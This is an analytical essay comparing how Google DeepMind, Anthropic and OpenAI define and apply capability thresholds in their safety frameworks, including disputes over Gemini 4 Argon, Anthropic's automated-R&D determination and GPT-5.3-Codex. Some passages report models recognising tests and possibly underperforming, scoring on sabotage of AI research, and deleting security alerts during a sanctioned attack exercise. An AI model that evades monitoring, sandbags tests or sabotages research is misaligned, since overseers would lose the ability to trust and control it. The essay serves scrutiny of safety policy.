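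Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" for lesser risks. A model reaches the tracked level for weapons if it creates a "material risk" of attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". The difference matters because a model at the critical level also needs a safety case, a reviewable argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. But Google does not say where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, so an attack that killed 50 people could belong to either level. The glossary in version 3.1 explains procedural terms such as "internal deployments" but not "significant", "severe" or "low to medium resourced".

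### The levels for AI research

Google DeepMind has one critical capability level for models that speed up AI research and a higher one for models that automate it. It removed the numbers and dates from the lower level in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Element | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration: status | The model "could" accelerate research | It "can" or "has been used to" accelerate development | It "has been used to" accelerate development |
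| Acceleration: measure | Pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory, as an example | AI progress | AI progress |
| Acceleration: amount | "Significantly", for example by 3 times | "Substantially", for example by 2 times | "Substantially" |
| Acceleration: comparison period | None given | 2020 to 2024 | "Historical rates" |
| Automation: scope | The whole AI research and development pipeline | The whole pipeline | The work of "any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities |
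| Automation: cost | A "fraction of human labor costs" | "Competitive" with people who use AI tools | "Approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" |

Between versions 1.0 and 2.0, Google changed the threshold from 3 times the pace of algorithmic progress to 2 times the pace of AI progress. The lower number does not necessarily make the threshold stricter, because algorithmic progress means better methods, while AI progress also comes from more computation and data. Suppose a model triples the pace of progress from better methods without affecting the rest. If better methods account for half of all progress, overall progress becomes (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 1) = 2 times as fast, and the two thresholds are equivalent. If they account for only a third, overall progress becomes about 1.7 times as fast, so the model reaches the version 1.0 level but not the version 2.0 level. Google did not say how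 to measure either kind of progress.

The result can also depend on the comparison period. For example, an index of AI ability might rise by 10 points a year from 2020 to 2022, 20 points a year in 2023 and 2024, and 30 points a year in 2025 and 2026.

| Comparison period | Average yearly rise | Current rate (30 points) as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2024 | 14 points | 2.1 |
| 2023 and 2024 | 20 points | 1.5 |
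| 2020 to 2026 | 18.6 points | 1.6 |

Under version 2.0, progress has more than doubled. Under version 3.0, Google could choose any of the three periods as the "historical" one and decide whether the resulting multiple was substantial. If it included recent years, each acceleration would raise the baseline for measuring the next one.

Version 3.0 also changed when a model can reach the level. Under version 1.0, a model that "could" accelerate research can reach it before anyone uses the model that way. Under version 3.0, the model must already have accelerated AI progress, and evaluators must be able to attribute the acceleration to the model rather than to more staff or chips. Google recommends stronger security at this level because a thief could use the model to build more powerful ones. But a model could pose that risk well before Google had used it long enough to see an effect on the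 pace of progress.

The cost condition for automation has become easier to meet because it now requires a comparable cost rather than a fraction of the original. If a research team costs $5 million a year and a model can do its work for $4.9 million, the cost is comparable, but few people would call it a fraction. The condition also refers to "any team", which could mean every team or at least one. A model that automated only one small group's work would reach the level if the phrase means at least one team, but not if it means every team. Google probably means every team, since it warns that a model at this level could quickly lead to abilities far beyond its other thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic chose different measures for their own AI research thresholds.

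### How alert thresholds work

Google runs "early warning evaluations", which test the abilities that matter for each level. It sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level, as Anthropic did with its own tests in 2023. In version 1.0, Google called this threshold a "pass" condition and aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.0 instead calls for an assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version is meaningfully more capable.

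When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and write a response plan. Most plans involve applying safeguards. In version 1.0, if the required safeguards were not ready, Google would pause development or release, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. Under version 2.0, a plan "may" include a pause. Google removed the reference to a pause in version 3.0.

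Google can also move the alert threshold if models are improving so fast that the warning would come too late. Under version 3.1, it may also update the threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable because an easy test can produce false alarms. However, the framework gives no scores for any alert threshold, so the public cannot tell from the framework when Google has moved one.

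For AI research, version 3.0 lets Google base an alert on information about its own progress instead of test scores. Google argues that criminals may work harder than its evaluators to get dangerous help from a model, but that nobody is likely to work much harder than Google on using a model for AI research. Its own experience is therefore good evidence, although outsiders cannot easily check it.

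### The cyber alerts for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Version 3.0 also removed a numerical threshold from Google's cyber level. Under version 2.0, a model reached one of the two cyber levels if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more", meaning at least tenfold. Version 3.0 instead requires "sufficient uplift" for additional expected harm at severe scale.

Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0 and found that it had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a summary Google DeepMind published in February, reports the same finding for the next model. ConductAtlas quotes Google's report that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but "still does not reach the levels of uplift required". Google added that it was continuing to apply safeguards in this area.

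That passage compares the model with the previous one and states a conclusion. It includes neither a test score nor the amount of uplift the level requires. Google DeepMind publishes its test results in separate safety reports, but someone still has to decide whether those results meet the written description, as with OpenAI's indicative scores.

Alert thresholds therefore give operational detail about when to investigate a model, but not about how to decide whether it has reached the critical level. Once Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold, that threshold could not show how much closer its successor was to the critical level. That judgement depended on criteria that the framework does not contain. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight documents from four developers, similarly observes that the evidence that matters most to a decision can stay inside the company.

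Google has a reason to keep its test questions private, as Anthropic did with its list of weapons capabilities, but that reason is much weaker for cut-off scores. Google could publish the score that triggers an alert and the score that would normally count as reaching the level without revealing any questions.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its latest frontier model, in October. In the report's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, Google says it "cannot rule out" that the model without safeguards is "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information. Google responded by adding safeguards.

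When OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent and Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4, each was unsure whether its model had crossed a threshold. Google's summary is a weaker statement, because it leaves in doubt whether Argon is even getting close to one. Yet Mowshowitz interpreted the findings as the model "potentially crossing key thresholds". The framework does not settle which interpretation is right, because its rules for accepting risk depend on whether a model has reached a level and have no category for a model that may be approaching one.

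The wording is even stranger for a third threshold, the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. Saying that Google cannot rule out that Argon is approaching this level therefore expresses uncertainty about whether there is reason to be uncertain. If Google already cannot rule out that Argon could significantly undermine control, Argon has reached the level.

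Mowshowitz found the report frustrating because he often had "no way to tell" what its scores meant, and he called its table of thresholds sloppy and confusing. He noted that developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. He thought the major developers' decisions had been reasonable so far, but warned that this approach fails if a company's leaders only want to look safe. Google arranged independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, which gives outsiders some check on the results. But Mowshowitz reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, and that the effect on its behaviour is unclear. If a model behaves differently during tests it recognises, it could score below an alert threshold it would otherwise reach.

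Google DeepMind reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and says that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. The continued need for people is good evidence that Argon has not reached the automation level, which requires a model to do all of a team's work. It is much weaker evidence about the acceleration level, because researchers can stay involved and still work several times as fast. Under version 2.0, a reader could have asked whether progress had doubled from its 2020 to 2024 rate. The current framework gives no figure for judging whether acceleration is "significant".

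## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic kept a number in its AI research threshold after Google had removed the figures from its own. Since version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, meeting the threshold has roughly meant that AI progress doubles in speed. Anthropic has since revised what has to double, what it compares the pace with and how much of the increase AI has to cause. In a system card dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model had not met the threshold. In a share prospectus the next day, it stated that the company had met it.

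### The wording from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic added the threshold in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, because the pace of progress might exceed its ability to evaluate new risks. A model could reach the threshold either by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote researcher or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning much faster growth in effective compute. In version 2.1, Anthropic split these into separate thresholds and named the entry-level one AI R&D-4.

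Automating junior researchers' work and speeding up AI progress are very different thresholds. If a company's experiments are mostly held up by a shortage of chips, a model could do all the junior researchers' work and barely change the pace of progress.

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold. The new threshold covered AI systems that could fully automate, or "dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. Anthropic decided to test only for AI research at first, partly because faster AI research could quickly bring about all the other threats. Under its working definition, a model would reach the threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

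Readers pointed out that the threshold's wording was unclear. Anthropic explained in its changelog that it could refer to doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, released in April, specified the rate of progress. It also added that the threshold is crossed if models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

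| Element | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Policy in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A model could fit two years of progress into one | Models could replace all research staff, OR progress doubles | Models could replace all research staff, OR progress doubles |
| Evidence of doubling | What a model "could" do | Anthropic must "observe or expect" it | Anthropic must "observe or expect" it |
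| Baseline | AI progress from 2018 to 2024 | The pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions | That pace, and the fastest extended progress Anthropic has observed without them |
| Role of AI | The model does the compressing | "Plausible" that automation substantially explains the doubling | Plausible that automation explains a substantial part of it |
| Cost of replacing staff | Not applicable | "Competitive", meaning within a factor of 5 | Competitive |

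Anthropic said on its website that the April edits did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but it acknowledged in version 3.1's changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent. The changelog's description is more accurate. The threshold in version 3.0 depended on what a model could do. In version 3.1, it depends on how fast AI capabilities are advancing across the whole field, and Anthropic can judge it met before any model has produced the acceleration.

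The July wording in the table comes from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic's changelog lists no change to this threshold in versions 3.2 or 3.3, so Anthropic probably added the extra baseline in version 3.4. Anthropic's August Risk Report uses the revised threshold, which SiliconANGLE quotes as a doubling "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* and observed that the definitions had gone from simple statements to more detailed ones.

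As with Google's acceleration level, the choice of baseline can determine whether the threshold is crossed. Suppose an index of AI ability rose by an average of 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, would now rise by 15 points a year without AI's help, and had a fastest sustained rise without such help of 18 points a year. A doubling then requires 20 points a year under version 3.0, 30 under version 3.1 and 36 under the July policy. If the index is actually rising by 32 points a year, Anthropic has crossed the thresholds in versions 3.0 and 3.1 but not the July one. If progress has to double against both baselines, the July change can only make the threshold harder to reach or leave it where it was.

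### Doubled progress and doubled output

A footnote to version 3.1 gives a numerical example. If in a normal year a developer uses 3 times as much computing power and its methods become 3 times as efficient, its effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute has to grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

Because each year's growth multiplies the last, logarithms give the pace of progress:

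pace compared with a normal year = log(growth in effective compute) ÷ log(9)

In this example, added computing power and better methods each account for half of a normal year's progress, and each contributes a factor of 3. Doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in one year instead of a 9-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3) in a single year.

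| Case | Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency of methods | Growth in effective compute | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 1 |
| Methods improve twice as fast | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 1.5 |
| Methods improve three times as fast | 3 times | 27 times | 81 times | 2 |
| Computing power grows three times as fast | 27 times | 3 times | 81 times | 2 |

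A model that doubled the researchers' output would therefore fall short of the threshold even if methods improved twice as fast. Methods might not improve that fast, since Anthropic also notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

In practice, AI can increase output much more than it speeds up progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the results of informal polls and interviews that METR collected from Anthropic's staff in 2026. People using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain that staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR estimated that progress had sped up only about twofold. If Anthropic had chosen the productivity reading in April and trusted such self-reports, it would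 have crossed the threshold with Mythos 5 or earlier.

People may exaggerate in self-reports, and they may use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. But even an accurate figure of 12 would be consistent with a twofold acceleration, because researchers still need computing power to run their experiments, and twelve times as much work on less promising ideas does not yield twelve times as many discoveries.

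In the last row of the table, progress doubles because the developer bought far more chips, so the doubling does not cross the threshold. Anthropic is concerned about a feedback loop in which better models do more of the research and produce still better models, and buying chips does not by itself create one. Anthropic therefore requires that continuing the trend could lead to even greater acceleration. The requirement is still loose, because it only has to be "plausible" that automation "substantially" explains the doubling, and Anthropic has not said how large a share is substantial.

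The requirement about continuing the trend suggests that one big jump should not count, but it does not specify how many months make a trend. The number of months can change the result. Suppose the normal pace is 15 points a year and a company releases a model that is 9 points better than one from three months earlier. At that rate the index would rise by 36 points a year, more than double the normal pace. But if the next 9 points take nine months, the total for the year is 18 points, only 1.2 times the normal pace. The July baseline of "extended" progress prevents Anthropic from choosing an unusually fast or slow few months for comparison.

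### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

In February 2026, when the entry-level threshold still applied, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. Anthropic admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had reduced them. It did something similar in a published report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. When it released Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every future model that was clearly more capable.

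The first Risk Report, also in February, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this claim, which does not imply that the risk was high. METR (2026) released two versions of the review in May, and the second covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

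In its August report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic judged its overall pace under the new wording. According to Zinner, it wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but believed that AI had become a key factor in keeping the pace high. It concluded that its models had not met the threshold, but with less confidence than before, partly because its most concrete tests had, according to the summary on Webull, begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models.

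METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had read the unredacted report. According to Zinner, METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

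A result of 1.97 is below 2, so Anthropic's public statement was literally correct. But nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%. Whether a numerical threshold has been met can still depend on judgement if the measurement is much less precise than the number.

In September, Anthropic published a different kind of evidence, an index of how much of its AI research and development AI performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured. As with Gemini 4 Argon, the continued need for people is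 evidence against full automation but much weaker evidence about acceleration.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed later that month. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the model's system card. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) He also cites a figure of about 1.7 from the system card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models, and about 1.9 once the calculation includes recent internal models. An estimate of "at least 1.5" doesn't exclude a doubling, so it could not by itself have ruled out that the threshold had been crossed.

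### METR's investigation

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. It compared the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. From October 2025, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess for the overall acceleration was a factor of 2, and Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3.

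The finding depends partly on three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He argues that this explanation fails once the internal models are included. Outsiders therefore cannot tell one jump from a sustained acceleration using released models alone.

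METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. If compute and methods each account for half of Anthropic's normal progress, as in the footnote's example, a pace of 1.9 with unchanged compute growth would mean that methods were improving about 2.8 times as fast as before. METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. According to Rodriguez, these could have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI.

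This estimate also means that the size of the speedup depends on the baseline. Suppose that progress is twice its former pace, that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and that the effects of the different causes add together. Without AI, progress would then be 1.2 times its former pace. The current pace is therefore double the past pace, but only about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) what Anthropic would expect today without AI.

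Under version 3.1, which uses only the second comparison, Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold. Under version 3.0, whether it had crossed would also depend on how the former pace compared with 2018 to 2024. The separate requirement about the cause makes more sense if Anthropic meant a comparison with the past, because a doubling compared with a world without AI's help is already due to AI. METR's range includes both a crossing and a near miss under either comparison.

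The public cannot check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the information could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, particularly for a company worried about the speed of AI progress, but the redactions mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything would not necessarily have produced agreement.

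Ajeya Cotra argued the next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, had no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report. She interpreted the policy as requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause of the speedup. METR's central estimates support her under that interpretation. Her case is weaker at the lower end of METR's range, where progress is only 1.3 times as fast, and if the comparison is instead with a present-day world without AI's help.

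Mowshowitz was not surprised by the acceleration and was more critical of the people who were. He noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These errors matter because a company's expectations can be enough to meet the threshold, and well-informed people had recently been wrong by enough to change whether it was met.

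### The prospectus and the Mythos 5.2 system card

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work. It filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, lists an offering of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Zinner compared the successive texts and the system card.

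| Date | Document | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to identify an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It does not consider that this model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
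| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The system card and the second amendment are compatible because Anthropic assessed one model in the card and the direction of its research in the amendment. It also wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all its research staff. Because the threshold's wording is "observe or expect", a forecast of a doubling is enough to meet it, even if no existing model has caused one. Anthropic stated that its decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models.

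This combination would have been much harder to defend under version 3.0, which required a determination that "a model could compress" two years of progress into one. A model Anthropic had not yet built would not naturally have counted, so the November decision depends on the wording Anthropic introduced in April.

The first amendment's phrase "may imminently meet" is harder to reconcile with the policy. Expecting progress to double soon is enough to meet the threshold, so if Anthropic expected this on 2 November, it had already met the threshold. The phrase is consistent with the policy only if Anthropic then considered a doubling possible but did not yet expect it, as it did eight days later. METR's report appeared between the two filings, but Anthropic had already seen the underlying data, and it did not publicly explain why it had changed its mind.

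Anthropic also deleted the prospectus's statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The judgement on Mythos 5.2 did not require this. Anthropic may have thought the statement would confuse investors next to the new determination, or it may have been less sure about its internal models, which the Mythos 5.2 system card does not assess.

There is a good argument for letting expectations count. Benchmark scores measure how fast progress was when the models were being developed, so a doubling appears in the scores only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A company that waited for proof could pass the threshold months before it added the safeguards.

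Version 3.1 sets no time limit for the expected doubling and doesn't specify whether a 51% chance is enough. Someone who thinks AI will probably double the pace of research by 2030 "expects" a doubling, and so does someone who is almost certain of one within three months. Without a time limit, most people at a leading AI company could probably have met the condition, read literally, when Anthropic wrote it. A rule such as "at least 70% likely within six months" would let people judge the forecast afterwards.

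Two days after the determination, Zinner raised a related objection that Anthropic had not said which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR could at least examine an acceleration that had already appeared in Anthropic's data, but the material Anthropic had asked METR to withhold included its forecasts for future models. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies selling shares have strong reasons to disclose risks, so it is natural for a prospectus to include such a warning, though less natural for the public to learn there that a developer has reached one of its main safety thresholds.

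### What meeting the threshold requires

Anthropic did not commit to stopping at this threshold. Its own plan in version 3.1 includes ambitious research on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers, and systematic checks of whether Claude has developed dangerous goals. It also plans an "eyes on everything" system to log all critical AI development and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It wants its internal testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic reported in April that it had launched the security projects, so part of the plan was under way well before November.

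The recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models will not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

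The remaining commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which version 3.1 defines as models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the AI research threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and its public version omits important information, at least one outside organisation must review the full text. The definition of "highly capable" fits poorly with a threshold that Anthropic can meet without any particular model having crossed it. Under a literal reading, the November determination would not make Mythos 5.2 highly capable, so a report covering only that model would not require an outside review. METR's reviews of the earlier reports suggest that Anthropic may arrange one anyway.

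This gap affects the commitments to delay development less, because one of them also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development or release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic's expectations for future models could be enough to show that it will imminently develop one. Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one is harder to get, since OpenAI has said that it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher of its own. Under a separate commitment, if every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can already make a strong safety argument, Anthropic must match their precautions or wait.

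Anthropic wrote in the second amendment that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more. It had released Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, that week, after what it called a longer testing period. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research, told reporters that "pacing is not like pausing", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

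## OpenAI's autonomy terms and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic rewrote its AI research threshold after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. OpenAI still had an unclear phrase in its cybersecurity threshold when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog for AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models with "long-range autonomy", an ability for which OpenAI had no threshold and no robust test.

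### The High threshold for cybersecurity

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework gives each threshold a row with three columns. The High row for cybersecurity is abridged below.

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by running whole attacks automatically against "reasonably hardened targets" OR by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" security flaws automatically |
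| Risk | Attackers automate and scale up existing kinds of attack. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could compromise its ability to manage all other risks |
| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse, for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment, for "large-scale internal deployment"; contributions to better cyberdefence |

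Safeguards against misalignment protect against harm that a model causes without a malicious user. For example, OpenAI might monitor the model's actions or restrict what it can reach on the company's network.

OpenAI specified an actor and a baseline in its biological threshold, but neither in the capability column here. "Reasonably hardened" is also vague. A hardened system is one set up to resist attack, which could describe both a small firm's patched web server and a bank's payment network.

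In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman called this threshold "pretty vague". He worried that models would greatly strengthen human attackers before they automated anything, and so do a lot of damage while staying below High. The threshold's wording partly addresses this worry, since "including" makes automation only one example of how a model might remove bottlenecks. But OpenAI gave no other example, and it later tested GPT-5.3-Codex only against the two forms of automation.

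### Autonomy as an explanation or a condition

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column but not in the safeguards column. It could just explain why OpenAI wants safeguards against misalignment, because a model that is good at hacking might escape the company's control if it could also act alone for long periods. OpenAI would then need the safeguards for every High model it uses internally on a large scale. The phrase could instead be a condition, so that OpenAI needs the safeguards only for High models that also have long-range autonomy.

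| A model that is High in cybersecurity and | Autonomy as an explanation | Autonomy as a condition |
|---|---|---|
| has long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| clearly lacks it | Safeguards required, but OpenAI can cite the lack of autonomy as one | Not required |
| might have it | Safeguards required | Unclear |

The layout of the row favours the explanation. OpenAI wrote a condition into the safeguards column, "for large-scale internal deployment", and could have added autonomy there. The framework also already lets OpenAI claim "Lack of Autonomous Capability" in a Safeguards Report, the document in which its staff argue that they have reduced a risk enough. If the safeguards were needed only for autonomous models, that claim would have little use in the cybersecurity category.

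The row's purpose favours the condition. OpenAI calls its safeguards "risk-specific" and chooses them by first identifying the plausible ways the risk could arise in a particular deployment. If a model cannot act alone for long enough to escape control, the risk in the second half of the column does not arise, so the safeguards have nothing to prevent.

The readings differ mainly in who has the burden of proof. If autonomy is an explanation, OpenAI has to show that a High model lacks it. If autonomy is a condition, OpenAI can go ahead without the safeguards until someone shows that the model has it, unless OpenAI applies a precautionary rule.

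### What long-range autonomy means

OpenAI defined long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, "without being directed by a human", a long sequence of actions sufficient to bring about a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. The model must also be able to deceive people when the attack requires it. The definition describes a type of behaviour but does not specify a length of time, success rate or test.

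Long-range autonomy is a research category, so it has no High or Critical levels. OpenAI uses research categories for abilities that it cannot yet measure rigorously, or that do no direct harm but could weaken its other protections. As a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, OpenAI listed requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model was High or Critical in any tracked category. It added that it would decide how the ability should affect its governance as the category matured. This suggests that long-range autonomy did not yet determine which safeguards a High model needed.

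Stein-Perlman noticed the problem on the day OpenAI published version 2, ten months before the dispute. He wrote that High cybersecurity capability was the only clear trigger for misalignment safeguards, but added in footnotes that the safeguards might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. He called the resulting interpretation "confusing". He also noted that OpenAI had promised to publish test results for its tracked categories but not for its research categories, so the public might never see the evidence on autonomy.

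### The assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex

In November 2025, OpenAI rated an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below High in cybersecurity but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". OpenAI therefore had about three months to clarify the row before needing to apply it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, explains how the company reached its High rating. OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm, found that the attackers had needed three skills, and set a minimum score on a test of each.

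| Skill | Test | Result for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting security flaws | Hacking puzzles at a professional level | Matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Consistency | Attacks on 34 web applications with known flaws | 90%, compared with 87% |
| Running an attack from start to finish | 15 scenarios in simulated networks | Passed 80%, compared with 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three minimums. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. If the web application test decided this rating, the minimum was between 87% and 90%, a gap of about one application in 34. A model passed a network scenario if it succeeded once in 16 attempts, so the 80% measures the model's best performance rather than its reliability.

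OpenAI considered high scores on the three tests necessary for High but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks had no active defenders. It designated the model High as a precaution, as it had done with ChatGPT agent, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Chief executive Sam Altman was less careful on social media, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026).

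The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks, which suggests that it could not yet plan and carry out a complex operation. But OpenAI thought that the network scenarios showed "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

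Some results concern the other part of the risk, that a model could get around monitoring. In one simulated network, the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the security system and deleted the alerts it had set off. OpenAI had told it to attack the network, so this shows skill rather than a tendency to escape. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.3-Codex a mean score of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotaging AI research, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Deceptive behaviour remained rare, and the sabotage tasks were short and explicitly assigned. But Apollo warned that the improvement might weaken safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI had used this kind of argument to explain why it did not need the misalignment safeguards.

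OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cyber ability differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It rated the model High in cyber ability because it could not rule that ability out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. The two abilities overlap, since OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy gives a cyberattack as the example, and OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the model automating whole cyber operations. They are not identical, because a model might be able to run an hour-long attack on a target that a person chose but not manage a long campaign or trick an employee into revealing a password. But if OpenAI had applied the same caution to both, it would have had to rule out long-range autonomy before going without the safeguards.

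### The accusation and OpenAI's defence

In a note near the end of the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and might suggest that any internal deployment of a High model needed the safeguards. It said its "intended meaning" was that they were needed when High cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

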